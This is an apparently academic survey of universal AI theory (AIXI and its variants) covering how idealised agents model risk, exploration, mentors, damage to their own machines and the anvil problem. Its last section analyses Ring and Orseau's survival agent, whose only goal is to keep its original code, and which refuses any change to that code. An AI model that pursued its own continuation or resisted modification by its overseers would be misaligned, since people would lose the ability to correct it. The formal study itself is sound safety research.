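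Updating on survival also fits the plans the agent would make in advance. At the start, a plan for step 11 matters only if the agent is still alive then, which has probability 1 in the safe environment and 0.35 in the risky one. Multiplying these probabilities by the equal prior weights gives the same proportions as the agent's beliefs at step 11. An agent that did not update on survival would weight the two environments equally at step 11, and might abandon the plan it had judged best at the start.

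Even so, a well-calibrated agent can do much worse than one that knows the true environment. In the perilous environment, always taking the safe action 1 is worth 1. Always taking action 2, which carries a 50% chance of death at each step, is worth only 2/3, so AIμ always takes action 1. In the deathless copy, always taking action 2 is worth 2. An agent that gives the perilous environment weight p and the copy weight 1 − p therefore expects 2 − 4p/3 from always taking action 2, and it prefers action 2 whenever p is below 3/4.

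With equal weights, the agent takes action 2 at once, expecting 4/3. Each step it survives lowers its belief that the environment is perilous, first to 1/3, then 1/5, then 1/9, and makes it less likely to stop. If the environment really is perilous, the agent has one chance in 1,024 of surviving ten steps. An agent that starts with p above 3/4 always takes action 1, and because that action carries no risk, its belief never changes.

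## Untried dangers, exploration and the risk of being destroyed

The agent's estimate of its chance of dying goes to 0 only along the actions it takes (Theorem 11). It may have quite different beliefs about actions it has never tried, and experience may never correct them.

### The cliff

Martin and colleagues illustrate this with a cliff. At each step the agent can stay, which is safe and always brings the same percept e, or jump, after which no percept ever arrives. Suppose the agent considers only this environment and one in which jumping is harmless, with a weight of 1/2 each. As long as the agent stays, both environments give its percepts probability 1, so Bayes' rule never changes the weights. After a million steps, the estimated chance of dying is still 0 for staying and 50% for jumping. The agent expects to live for ever only because it expects to keep staying.

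The paper compares the cliff with its normalised version. Strictly, the normalised version is undefined after a jump, but the argument still works if it is replaced by any environment that supplies percepts after a jump.

Martin and colleagues also write that AIXI will never jump. For AIμ this follows from Theorem 7, but for an agent that doesn't know the environment it depends on the weights it gives the candidate environments. Suppose staying brings a reward of 0.5 at every step, and in the harmless candidate jumping brings a reward of 1 at every step afterwards. If the agent assigns probability p to the jump being fatal, jumping is worth 1 − p. With p = 0.6 the agent stays for ever and p never changes. With p = 0.4 it jumps at once. If the harmless candidate gives only the usual percept after a jump, jumping gains nothing, so any positive p keeps the agent on the cliff.

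### A temptation with a 1% risk

A small risk leads to the opposite pattern, because the agent can take it and survive. Suppose a safe action brings a reward of 0.7 at every step, while a tempting action brings 1 but has a 1% chance of killing the agent before each reward arrives. With a discount factor of 0.99, always taking the tempting action is worth about 0.50, less than the 0.7 from always taking the safe one, so AIμ chooses the safe action.

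An agent that is unsure whether the risk exists gives equal weight to this environment and to a copy of it without the risk of death, where the tempting action is worth 1. The agent expects a value of 0.75 from that action, so it takes it. Each time it survives the action, its odds that it is in the risky environment are multiplied by 0.99 (Theorem 10).

| Uses survived | Belief in the risk | Estimated chance of dying at the next use | Expected value of going on | Chance of getting this far if the risk is real |
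|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50% | 0.75 | 100% |
| 100 | 27% | 0.27% | 0.87 | 37% |
| 300 | 5% | 0.05% | 0.98 | 5% |

As in the perilous environment, the agent has less reason to stop after each use it survives. If the risk is real, the value of continuing is still only 0.50 after 300 uses.

If the agent's starting belief in the danger is above about 59.7%, it always plays safe here and learns nothing about the danger. With a lower starting belief, it takes the risk and can only become more confident that doing so is safe.

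### A prior that forbids every experiment

Leike and Hutter take the cautious side to its extreme. They show that a badly chosen prior can make AIXI treat every departure from a given routine as ruinous. Let π be any computable policy, such as always doing nothing, and let ξ be any universal mixture. They define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, ν switches to a reward of 0 for ever. They then build a new mixture

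ξ′ = 1/2 · ν + ε/2 · ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. This is still a universal mixture, because every environment in ξ keeps some weight.

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same percepts, so their relative weights stay at 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε). Any other action has value 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its value in the mixture is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Following π has the same value in the mixture as in ξ. As long as that value is greater than ε, the only optimal action is the one π prescribes.

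With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that any deviation from π ruins it, and it will follow π as long as it expects π to earn more than a hundredth of the maximum reward. Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior. Their punishment is a reward of 0 forever, but by Theorem 5 the agent would behave the same way if ν stopped sending percepts instead, and it would then believe that every untried action is fatal.

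A poor choice of programming language does much less harm to a pure predictor than to an agent. Solomonoff's method makes a limited number of errors on any computable sequence, and a change of language raises the limit only by a constant. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, but an agent sees only what follows the action it took, so it can keep a wrong belief about actions it hasn't taken indefinitely.

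Leike and Hutter designed this prior to be dogmatic, so the theorem doesn't show that ordinary priors are dogmatic too. But nobody has found a natural choice of language that would rule out such priors, and milder versions of the same bias persist for the same reason.

### Agents that must try everything

The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than seems best according to its beliefs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* suggests Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a candidate environment at random according to the current weights and acts for a while as if it were the true one. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) adds a simpler rule, ε-greedy exploration, to Self-AIXI, an agent that learns to predict the values of its own actions. Under this rule, the agent takes a random action with a small fixed probability.

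If an agent on the cliff picks one of the two actions at random in 1% of steps, it has a 0.5% chance of jumping at each step and lasts 200 steps on average.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that no exploration rule avoids this problem if it meets a common standard of success, strong asymptotic optimality. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap between the best possible value from its current position and the value of its own policy goes to 0 with probability 1. An agent in an inescapable trap meets this standard, because no other policy would do better there.

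Cohen and colleagues use environments that are proper probability measures, so percepts never stop and death has to happen within an endless history. They deliberately leave open what counts as being destroyed. It could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that future percepts no longer depend on the agent's actions. Their theorem covers any event, meaning any set of endless histories to which the theory assigns a probability. They even suggest defining destruction formally by whether the reader, looking at a history, would say the agent seems to have been destroyed.

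Destruction is "accessible infinitely often" if four things exist:

- a computable policy that could bring it about,
- a type of situation that an algorithm can recognise and that keeps recurring for ever,
- a fixed number of steps k, and
- a fixed probability ε above 0,

such that following the policy for k steps from any of these situations would destroy the agent with probability at least ε. If this stops being true, destruction has become inaccessible, and an agent that still exists is "incapacitated". Cohen and colleagues compare it to a patient in a mental hospital who is not allowed a pen.

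The theorem also depends on the No Heaven assumption, under which the value of the agent's situation in the true environment does not come arbitrarily close to 1, the value of receiving the maximum reward forever. Occasional maximum rewards are allowed. Under this assumption, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent is destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

The proof first shows that the agent must try everything:

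1. Take any computable plan and any recognisable situation that recurs for ever. Suppose the agent carries out the plan from that situation only n − 1 times.
2. Define an environment ν that is identical to the true environment μ until the n-th attempt and gives the maximum reward for ever after it. If μ is computable, so is ν.
3. The agent never makes the n-th attempt, so it sees the same percepts in ν as in μ. By No Heaven, the value of its policy stays below 1 by a fixed margin.
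4. Each time the situation recurs, the best policy in ν makes the n-th attempt and has value 1. The gap never closes, so the agent fails the standard in ν, which contradicts the premise.

This argument covers one-step plans directly, and induction extends it to longer ones. The agent therefore tries every such plan infinitely often. If one of these plans destroys the agent with probability at least ε on each attempt, the chance that the agent survives n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 1%, this bound is about 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000.

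The agent on the cliff has to jump sooner or later because, in some computable environment, an endless reward lies at the bottom. One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never find out.

The word "incapacitated" makes the result sound bleaker than it sometimes is. An agent that builds an indestructible fence along the only cliff in its world has also made its destruction inaccessible, but few people would call that a loss of capacity. The theorem doesn't give the probability of each outcome, but destruction is the only possible one in an environment where a fatal action is always within reach.

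Thompson sampling meets only a weaker standard, which requires the gap to vanish on average over time. Such an agent is destroyed unless the opportunities for destruction become so rare that their share of all steps falls arbitrarily close to zero.

The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, because AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues use an example to show how a Bayesian agent stops exploring. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives a reward of 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a weight of 1/2 to the possibility that action 1 never gives a reward, and spreads the rest over all values of i, with less weight on later ones. Rewards are discounted by powers of 0.9.

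At the first step, trying action 1 once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, its belief that action 1 will never pay rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent never makes one. If action 1 starts paying at step 150, the agent misses half of the available reward from then on. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that AIXI also stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, because agents that keep exploring risk being destroyed.

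### Letting a mentor explore

If an agent has to explore but can't do so safely, a mentor could choose the exploratory actions. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that does this. Like AIξ, it maximises expected reward under its current beliefs, but at some steps it lets the mentor pick the action. The mentor might be a person or an existing program, and need not be an expert.

Mentee assigns weights to candidate environments and to candidate descriptions of how the mentor behaves. Before each step, it works out how much it expects its beliefs to change if the mentor acts for one step, two steps and so on. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer to the mentor. Each length m contributes at most 1/(m(m + 1)) to the probability of deferring, and these limits add up to 1.

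The probability of deferring goes to 0 because Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, and if it kept deferring with more than some fixed probability, it would gain an infinite amount of information. In the long run, it correctly predicts what would happen under both the mentor's policy and its own. If the mentor's policy were clearly better, Mentee would switch to it. Its value therefore ends up at least as high as the mentor's, provided that its horizon stays bounded, as it does under geometric discounting.

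This guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality, but an agent can meet it without trying everything. Only exploration is as safe as the mentor, so Mentee can still misjudge an untried action, expect a high reward from it and destroy itself.

The test used a grid of 10 by 10 cells. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each cell was a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that entered a trap received −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor and more than three agents designed to be asymptotically optimal, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to its mentor in about 7% of steps.

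The mentor's perfect knowledge of the traps makes this an easy case. The experiment doesn't show what would happen with a mentor who overlooks some of the dangers.

### Assuming the worst about what has never happened

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, also make the agent's own choices cautious. Their agent ranks the candidate environments by current weight and keeps just enough of the most probable ones to cover more than a share b of the total weight, for example 95%. It then picks the policy whose lowest value across those environments is highest.

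The agent sometimes defers to a mentor. To decide when, it randomly draws one candidate environment and one description of the mentor according to their weights, and computes the value of the mentor's policy. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is 0. As with Mentee, it ends up doing at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers goes to 0.

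The main safety result is that an agent with a high enough b will probably never be the first to cause any given event E that has not happened before, such as its own destruction. The proof uses an environment μ_E, which is identical to the true environment μ until E happens and gives a reward of 0 forever afterwards. The two environments predict the same percepts until E happens, so the ratio of their weights doesn't change before then. If μ_E is among the candidates the agent keeps, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then chooses another action or, if every action has a worst-case value of 0, asks the mentor.

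The dogmatic prior works in the same way. The agent never tries the actions it expects to be catastrophic, so that expectation keeps its weight. Leike and Hutter treat this as a malfunction. Cohen and Hutter can use it as a safeguard because their agent has a mentor, who can show it that an untried action is harmless.

The weight of μ_E could still fall too low if the weight of μ itself fell. By a standard theorem on fair bets, the chance that the weight of μ ever drops to a c-th of its starting value is at most 1/c. The probability that the agent ever breaks the precedent is therefore at most

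(1 − b) / w(μ_E),

where w(μ_E) is the starting weight of μ_E. If that is 1/1024, keeping the risk below 1% takes a b of about 99.999%. If it is 2 to the minus 100, b must differ from 1 by less than 10 to the minus 32. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, so that μ has a large weight when the agent takes over.

The guarantee needs no definition of "bad", since it covers every event that a program can detect within given limits on time and memory. For the same reason, it stops the agent from being the first to do something good. It applies only to an agent whose true rewards never fall below some positive number. No known program could run such an agent unless the candidate environments were very simple.

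The agent doesn't become a copy of its mentor, however high b is. If the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives a reward of 1/2, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

Later work applies these ideas to other kinds of learners. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers training a learner with a penalty that keeps it close to a program that imitates a trusted person. An ordinary Bayesian imitator gives some probability to strange actions that it can't rule out, and the learner can exploit them. A pessimistic imitator avoids this problem, but there may be no policy close enough to it, so the learner may keep needing human help.

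*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a stronger guarantee under narrower assumptions. The learner can ask a mentor for help and transfer what it learns between similar states. Its regret, the total reward it loses compared with a benchmark, grows more slowly than the number of steps, and so does the number of questions it asks. Without a mentor, traps make such a guarantee impossible in general environments.

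*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option to abstain. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0, while acting can give a reward of up to 1 or an unlimited loss. If every new case is very different from those the learner has seen, it has no safe way to find out when acting is better than abstaining, so it can't keep its regret low. If the cases come independently from a fixed distribution, Plaut's algorithm keeps regret low by experimenting only where a mistake can't be catastrophic. Its regret bound grows exponentially with the number of features that describe a case, so the guarantee is most useful when there are few features.

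## Whether a universal agent can represent the destruction of its own machine

AIXI can predict that its percepts will stop. But an accident could damage the part of a real agent's machine that chooses its actions and leave its percepts intact. AIXI cannot represent such damage to itself, because its value formula treats its own future choices differently from everything else in the world.

### Stopped percepts and altered choices

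For the best policy, the recursive value takes a maximum over the next action:

V(h) = max over a of (1/Γₜ) · Σₑ ν(e | h, a) · [γₜ r + Γₜ₊₁ V(h a e)].

A universal agent's value function V takes a maximum over actions at the current step and at every later step. The environment ν can be almost anything, but no event in ν can replace that maximum with a worse way of choosing actions.

Suppose that at the first step, action 1 brings a reward of 0.6 and causes a power surge, while action 2 brings 0.5 and no surge. At every later step, action 2 brings 1 and action 1 brings nothing. The discounts are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Taking action 2 throughout is worth 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. The value of starting with action 1 depends on what the surge breaks:

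| What the surge breaks | Environment after the surge | Value AIμ expects | Value it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | As before | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The sensor cable | No more percepts | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| The motor cable | Actions have no effect, reward 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| The processor, which now always picks action 1 | As before | 0.8 | 0.3 |

AIμ avoids the surge if it would break either cable. If the surge would break the processor, AIμ accepts it, because action 2 would still bring a reward of 1 if the machine took it. More learning would not help, since AIμ already knows the environment perfectly.

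If an accident crushes the processor, the result depends on how the modeller defines a percept. If a percept is a signal that reaches a working processor, the percepts stop and the loss is 1. If it is a signal on the input wire, the percepts may continue, and the environment still determines what any signal on the output wire would do. AIμ then expects to go on choosing those signals. AIXI's candidate environments include both kinds, and it cannot learn from its percepts before the accident which kind is right.

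### The anvil problem

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only on a screen and affects only through a controller. He may not know which game he is playing, but he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside her environment and is made of the same material as everything else in it. AIXI is in Alexei's position, but any agent actually built would be in Emmy's.

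Critics of AIXI infer that it might drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens. The argument has four steps:

1. Every candidate environment takes actions as inputs and returns percepts. None of them determines how AIXI chooses its actions.
2. AIXI's values therefore assume that it will always choose the best action, whatever happens in the environment.
3. A real agent would run on a machine that an anvil could crush.
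4. Some candidate environments promise a reward for dropping the anvil, and the agent will eventually test one of them.

The first two steps follow from the definition of AIXI, and the third is plainly true, but the fourth doesn't follow. An agent that had to try every action would eventually drop the anvil, but AIXI stops exploring when it expects to gain too little from it. It will drop the anvil only if its weights make that look worthwhile. It is still true that damage to the processor matters to AIXI only through its effects on percepts.

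*The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue between a critic called Rob and AIXI's defender Xia, treats the anvil problem as part of a wider fault, which is that AIXI places itself outside the world. It lists three signs of this fault: "immortalism, preference solipsism, and lack of self-improvement". AIXI can expect its percepts to end, but the charge of immortalism is accurate if it means that AIXI expects to choose as well as ever for as long as percepts arrive.

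*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes a game, Heating Up, in which the agent's own computation affects the outcome even though its machine is not damaged. The agent can take one prize from a box with action P. Action X cracks the box open and yields ten prizes, but working out how to perform it takes a very large amount of computation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys all the prizes if the agent gets too hot. An agent that thinks hard and then settles for P gets 0, while one that chooses P without much thought gets 1. An environment in AIXI's sense cannot describe this game, because it receives the action P in both cases and has no input for the heat.

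Limiting the agent to what a real computer can do doesn't solve the problem. Soares considers a predictor that includes only programs that are below a certain length and take at most t computing steps per turn. Running them all takes the predictor more than t steps per turn, so any world that contains it also takes more than t steps. The predictor therefore gives probability zero to every world in which it exists.

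The full AIXI's candidate environments are all lower semicomputable. AIXI itself is not, so no candidate can contain an exact copy of it, though one can contain a good computable approximation.

### Teaching the agent to be careful

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Xia proposes solving the problem by lowering AIXI's rewards a little as it starts to lift the anvil, and rewarding it for moving away from the rim of a volcano. AIXI would learn to avoid both dangers without any concept of its own destruction.

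AIXI gives shorter programs more weight, which helps here. Suppose that its rewards have fallen steadily as the anvil rose. One candidate program continues the pattern and predicts a reward of 0 forever if AIXI drops the anvil. Another predicts the same rewards up to that point but adds a rule that dropping the anvil brings a reward of 1 forever. If the extra rule takes 20 bits, the second program has about a millionth of the weight of the first. With only these two candidates, AIXI would not drop the anvil if staying safe were worth more than a millionth of the maximum reward.

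But the lesson covers only the dangers that the designers thought of and others similar enough that a short program would treat them alike. It would not cover a danger that nobody anticipated and that gives no warning in the percepts.

A defender can also point out that any agent that learns by trial and error can make a fatal mistake. This is a good reply to the cliff example, where the agent doesn't know what a jump would do, but not to the power surge example, where AIμ accepts the surge with full knowledge of its environment.

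In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) doubts that the Heating Up game is a good objection. He argues that if an approximation of AIXI controls which calculations its hardware performs, it will learn what effects accompany them in the environment, including the heat. If it has no such control, he considers the game somewhat unfair, and the agent could still learn to predict that it will overheat. Wyeth thinks the objection is stronger if the heat makes the machine take actions that the agent did not intend. AIXI would not learn to predict those actions, because it plans its decisions instead of predicting them.

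He gives a simpler version, suggested by Samuel Alexander, in which a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site and radiation flips bits in its processor. Suppose that cleaning a contaminated room brings a reward of 1 per step, doing anything else there brings 0, and staying outside brings 0.5. In the room, the radiation makes the robot do something other than clean on 80% of steps. If the history records what the robot actually did, it shows that cleaning always brought 1 and other actions always brought 0. AIXI therefore plans to go back and clean at every step, which it values at 1 per step, but it would earn about 0.2.

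Wyeth and Hutter have devised a variant, which Wyeth calls hardened AIXI, that recomputes at every step what it would have chosen in the past and uses those choices instead of the recorded ones. In the example, this gives it a history in which it chose to clean every time and got a reward only 20% of the time, so it values the room at 0.2 and stays outside.

This works because a faulty machine can count as part of the environment. Let f(a′ | h, a) be the probability that the machine performs a′ when the agent has chosen a. For a single step, the environment and the fault together give a percept e the probability

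Σₐ′ f(a′ | h, a) · μ(e | h, a′).

If f is computable, the resulting environment is lower semicomputable, so it is already among the environments AIXI considers. Permanent damage is the case where f ignores the agent's choice from some moment on. An agent that has learned from small faults how physics affects its processor could therefore predict what an anvil would do to it. The entry *Anvil Problem* (Fox) on the AI Alignment Forum also mentions that redefining how AIXI responds to actions it would not have chosen may solve the problem in practice.

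However, the agent has to learn from faults that don't destroy it, and it must recalculate on the same machine that produced the fault, so the method needs a machine that still works correctly most of the time.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Hardened AIXI still does not predict its own choices. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study an agent that does, called joint AIXI. It applies Solomonoff's method to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, as if one program had produced both. To predict the next percept, it conditions on the history and the action it is considering.

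Joint AIXI's candidates assign probabilities to the agent's actions, so it treats those actions as evidence about the world. Suppose two candidates are equally likely. In one, the machine is intact, presses the left button with probability 0.9, and will earn a reward of 1 at every step. In the other, it is faulty, presses the left button with probability 0.1, and will earn nothing. The choice of button affects neither the machine's condition nor its rewards. Joint AIXI still gives the left button a value of 0.9 and the right one 0.1, because pressing the left button is evidence that the machine is intact. AIXI's candidates don't assign probabilities to actions, so it would give both buttons a value of 0.5.

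If the agent and the environment are independent in every candidate and have separate weights, an action changes only the weights of the candidate agents. Wyeth and Hutter show that the percept predictions are then equivalent to AIXI's, up to a constant factor. Joint AIXI differs from AIXI because of candidates in which the same program explains both the agent and the environment.

Joint AIXI can fail to learn a simple environment in which each percept repeats the agent's last action, 0 or 1. Every bit in the resulting history appears twice in a row, so Wyeth and Hutter can apply the theorems of Lattimore and colleagues about such sequences. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the whole sequence of percepts goes to 0. AIXI's probability for the same percepts never falls below the weight it gives this environment, so joint AIXI's probability can be smaller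 than AIXI's by more than any constant factor.

With normalisation, the joint mixture learns every deterministic environment, whatever actions the agent takes. Whether this also holds for stochastic environments is an open problem.

On the action sequences where joint AIXI fails, its loss does not go to 0. If this loss is interpreted as the estimated probability of death, joint AIXI repeatedly assigns a substantial probability to dying, even in a perfectly safe world. By Theorem 9, AIXI's estimate would go to 0 in that world for any sequence of actions.

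The actions that cause this failure form an uncomputable sequence chosen specifically to defeat the mixture. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions. This is hard to rule out because its choices need not be computable.

Joint AIXI doesn't solve the problem of the damaged processor either. It predicts its own actions, but Wyeth and Hutter define it as the optimal policy for its mixture, so its value calculation assumes it will choose the best action at every later step. It would therefore accept the power surge, valuing it at 0.8, even if it were almost sure that it would press the wrong button afterwards. It also ignores the possibility that no next action will occur, because although the joint semimeasure can lose probability before an action as well as before a percept, conditioning on the action removes the first kind of loss.

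Wyeth's self-reflective AIXI also plans differently. It predicts its own later actions instead of maximizing over them, and chooses the current action with the highest expected reward. If it assigns probability q to the surge ruining its processor, accepting the surge is worth 0.3 + 0.5 · (1 − q), so it refuses when q is above 10%.

This agent can learn only if its candidate models of the world can include the agent itself. Wyeth uses a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device. The oracle gives the agent and the other programs in its world equal computing power. Wyeth and Hutter regard an earlier agent of this kind, reflective AIXI, as an excellent approach to the problem. Unlike AIXI, it can learn about a world that contains agents like itself, but it still requires unlimited computation.

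An agent that predicts its own future choices may not trust itself to choose well. In an example Wyeth credits to a researcher called Diffractor, an agent wants to reach another island and swims very well, but it could let itself sink. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0. The agent jumps in only if it thinks the probability that it will swim is above 50%. If it starts at 40%, it stays on its island forever and never finds out that it would have swum. AIXI would jump in at once, because it assumes it will choose to swim once it is in the water.

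Wyeth calls this an inherent trade-off, since an agent that simply trusts its own plans can't account for damage that would disrupt them. He also proposed a theorem that enough trust in its own rule makes the agent nearly optimal, but he has since marked it as broken because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take.

### Agents that their environment computes

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, give up the separation between agent and environment altogether. They do it in two stages.

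In the first stage, the environment holds the agent's code and memory. At each step, the agent proposes the next version of itself, and the environment returns the version that will run. The environment may accept the proposal, improve it or destroy it. Unlike AIXI, such an agent can in principle predict that people will update its code.

Because the environment can read the agent's code, it can also give different agents different rewards. For every agent, there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. So no reward-maximising agent can do as well as all the others in every environment, even in the long run.

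At this stage, a device outside the world still runs the code, at unlimited speed. In the second stage, the environment also runs the code. The environment is then like a computer with several memory tapes, one of which holds the agent. The computer uses that tape just like the others.

Let π₁ be the agent's initial program and πₜ the contents of its memory at step t. Let ρ be the probability that the environment gives to each possible next content, and let u be a utility function that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each sequence of contents. The value is

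V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ over πₜ of ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)].

For each possible next state of the agent's memory, one adds the state's current utility to the value of what follows, then multiplies the total by the state's probability. The best agent is the initial program π₁ with the highest V(π₁) among all programs of at most l bits. Without this limit, the best program might be infinitely long. Orseau and Ring interpret l as the number of bits that the programmers are prepared to write. The limit applies only to the initial program, which may grow later.

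The only choice in the equation is that of π₁, made before anything happens, with no maximum over later actions. If the surge breaks the processor, ρ gives high probability to memory contents that lead to the wrong button being pressed, which lowers the value. With ρ and u set to match the earlier example, a program that accepts the surge scores 0.3 and one that refuses it scores 0.75. An anvil needs no special treatment either, because after it falls the memory contains rubble, and u assigns a value to that outcome.

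Orseau and Ring's approach also avoids a difficulty that Soares raises for agents that are part of their world. If both the agent and the world are deterministic, it is unclear what would happen if the agent did something it doesn't do. Orseau and Ring only compare what follows from different initial programs, so they never have to ask this about a running agent.

The equation, however, doesn't describe an agent that learns. Orseau and Ring note that only those who write the initial program make a genuine choice. The best program might learn a great deal, or it might avoid anvils by a fixed reflex, without representing u or its own machine. The definition doesn't require it to have beliefs about being destroyed.

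Someone also has to specify ρ. Orseau and Ring suggest a universal mixture adjusted by everything we know, but admit that we lack insight into the right one. Soares objects that ρ must already contain our beliefs about the world, so the equation does little to explain how an agent inside a world should form such beliefs. Wyeth and Hutter grant that the model seems to capture all the problems of being part of the world, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

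Orseau and Ring call their agents mortal, since the environment can change them completely, but they leave open what it means for one to live or die. The boundary between agent and environment may blur after the first step, and πₜ is then only the part of the world that the utility function evaluates. The utility may depend on whether a chosen pattern survives in a cellular automaton, for example, or on something unrelated to the agent's survival. Unlike AIXI, an agent in this framework has a machine that can break, but the framework has no precise definition of death comparable to AIXI's, which is a missing percept.

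More recent work on agents inside their world mostly concerns other limits. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) models an agent as a finite automaton that a much larger environment simulates. It proves that the agent's capacity always limits it, and that an agent seeking to keep adapting its behaviour does worse if it stops learning. The paper does not define an end for the automaton. Its internal states include every possible content of its part of the world, so a collision that scrambles that part is formally another input followed by another internal state.

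*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, from 2025, gives the agent a way to end through the probability missing from its policy, whose action probabilities can sum to less than one. But the missing probability covers only a failure to act, so it doesn't cover a machine that survives a power surge and then presses the wrong button at every step.

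## Agents whose only goal is to survive

AIXI misjudges damage to its own decision-making because its value formula assumes that it will always choose the best action. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) drop this assumption and let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program. Every agent in their model can lose its program, and one agent's only goal is to keep it.

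### An agent whose program can change

As in the first stage of Orseau and Ring's space-time embedded model, a device outside the world runs the agent's code at unlimited speed. Given the history, the code produces an action with three parts: an ordinary action, a proposal for the agent's next code, and instructions for a delusion box, which rewrites observations before the agent receives them. The environment returns an observation and the code c that will run at the next step.

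Ring and Orseau call an agent fully modifiable if its original code, c₀, picks the action with the highest value under

V(h, a) = Σₑ ρ(e | h, a) · [w · u(h a e) + V(h a e, c(h a e))].

Here ρ is the agent's mixture of environments, e contains both the observation and the new code c, u is a utility between 0 and 1, and w is the weight of that step. This formula uses c(h a e), the action that the new code would choose, where AIXI's formula would take the best next action.

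If the power surge in the earlier example rewrote the agent's code instead of breaking its processor, a fully modifiable agent that knew the environment would predict what the altered code would do and refuse the surge, whereas AIμ accepts it. The modifiable agent still can't foresee damage to the device that runs its code, because that device is not part of the environment.

Ring and Orseau call such agents mortal because their code can change so much that it no longer pursues their utility. Percepts continue after this kind of death, and its value isn't fixed. The original code evaluates its replacement's expected behavior with the original utility function, so the agent would lose no utility if the replacement did the job equally well.

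An agent may even give up its code willingly. In LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, a utility maximiser accepts a larger reward than it could get in any other way, on condition that it makes itself able to take only a default action from then on.

### Valuing nothing but the original code

The survival agent would refuse that offer. It is a fully modifiable agent whose utility at step t is 1 if its code cₜ is identical to its original code c₀, and 0 otherwise. It weights every step from t to t + m equally, for a fixed m, and ignores later steps. Its value is therefore the expected number of those steps at which it has its original code.

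With m = 100, an action that is certain to keep the code in place is worth 101. An action with a 2% chance of immediately and permanently deleting the code is worth 0.98 · 101, or about 99. An action that deletes the code for one step and then restores it is worth 100, so the agent prefers it to the 2% risk of permanent deletion.

The survival agent's choices don't depend on rewards. If the perilous environment made an agent lose its code instead of ending the interaction, the survival agent would always take the safe action, whatever constant a designer added to the rewards. The agent also has little use for the delusion box, which can change its observations but not the code that the environment returns. Ring and Orseau expect it to avoid the box because it needs accurate information about threats. The exception is an environment that modifies the agent for not using the box.

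### Why the survival agent stops exploring

An agent that understands its environment can plan better against danger, so the survival agent has some reason to explore. But according to Ring and Orseau's Statement 5, it will stop exploring in some environments. They use an environment called q_A, in which action 1 leaves the agent's code unchanged and action 0 deletes it for one step, after which q_A always restores it.

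The agent thus loses one step of utility each time it takes action 0. Ring and Orseau argue that once the agent considers q_A probable enough, it will never try action 0 again. If the real environment behaves like q_A up to the agent's last use of action 0 and quite differently afterwards, the agent will never find out. They give an argument rather than a full proof, using a technique that Orseau had applied to AIXI.

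Stopping is fine in q_A, where action 1 already gives the highest possible utility, but it can be a mistake if the untried action has become useful. Suppose the agent gives probability p to an environment where action 0 now also opens a shelter and a fault will permanently delete the code of any unsheltered agent right after the current step. With m = 100, taking action 0 leaves the agent 100 steps for certain, while taking action 1 leaves it 101 − 100p on average. The agent therefore tries action 0 only if p is above 1%. As with staying on the cliff, continuing with action 1 doesn't change p until the fault strikes.

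Unlike AIXI, which never receives a percept of its own death, the survival agent can learn from a temporary deletion. Its percepts include its code, so once restored, it finds a step in its history at which the code was missing. It can't learn from a permanent deletion, because the original code never runs again.

### A heart made of cells

Orseau and Ring then described a survival agent without an outside device, using the space-time embedded model, where the environment also runs the agent's code. The agent is a set of cells in a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells all change together by a fixed rule. In the best-known example, Conway's Game of Life, a live cell stays alive if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three.

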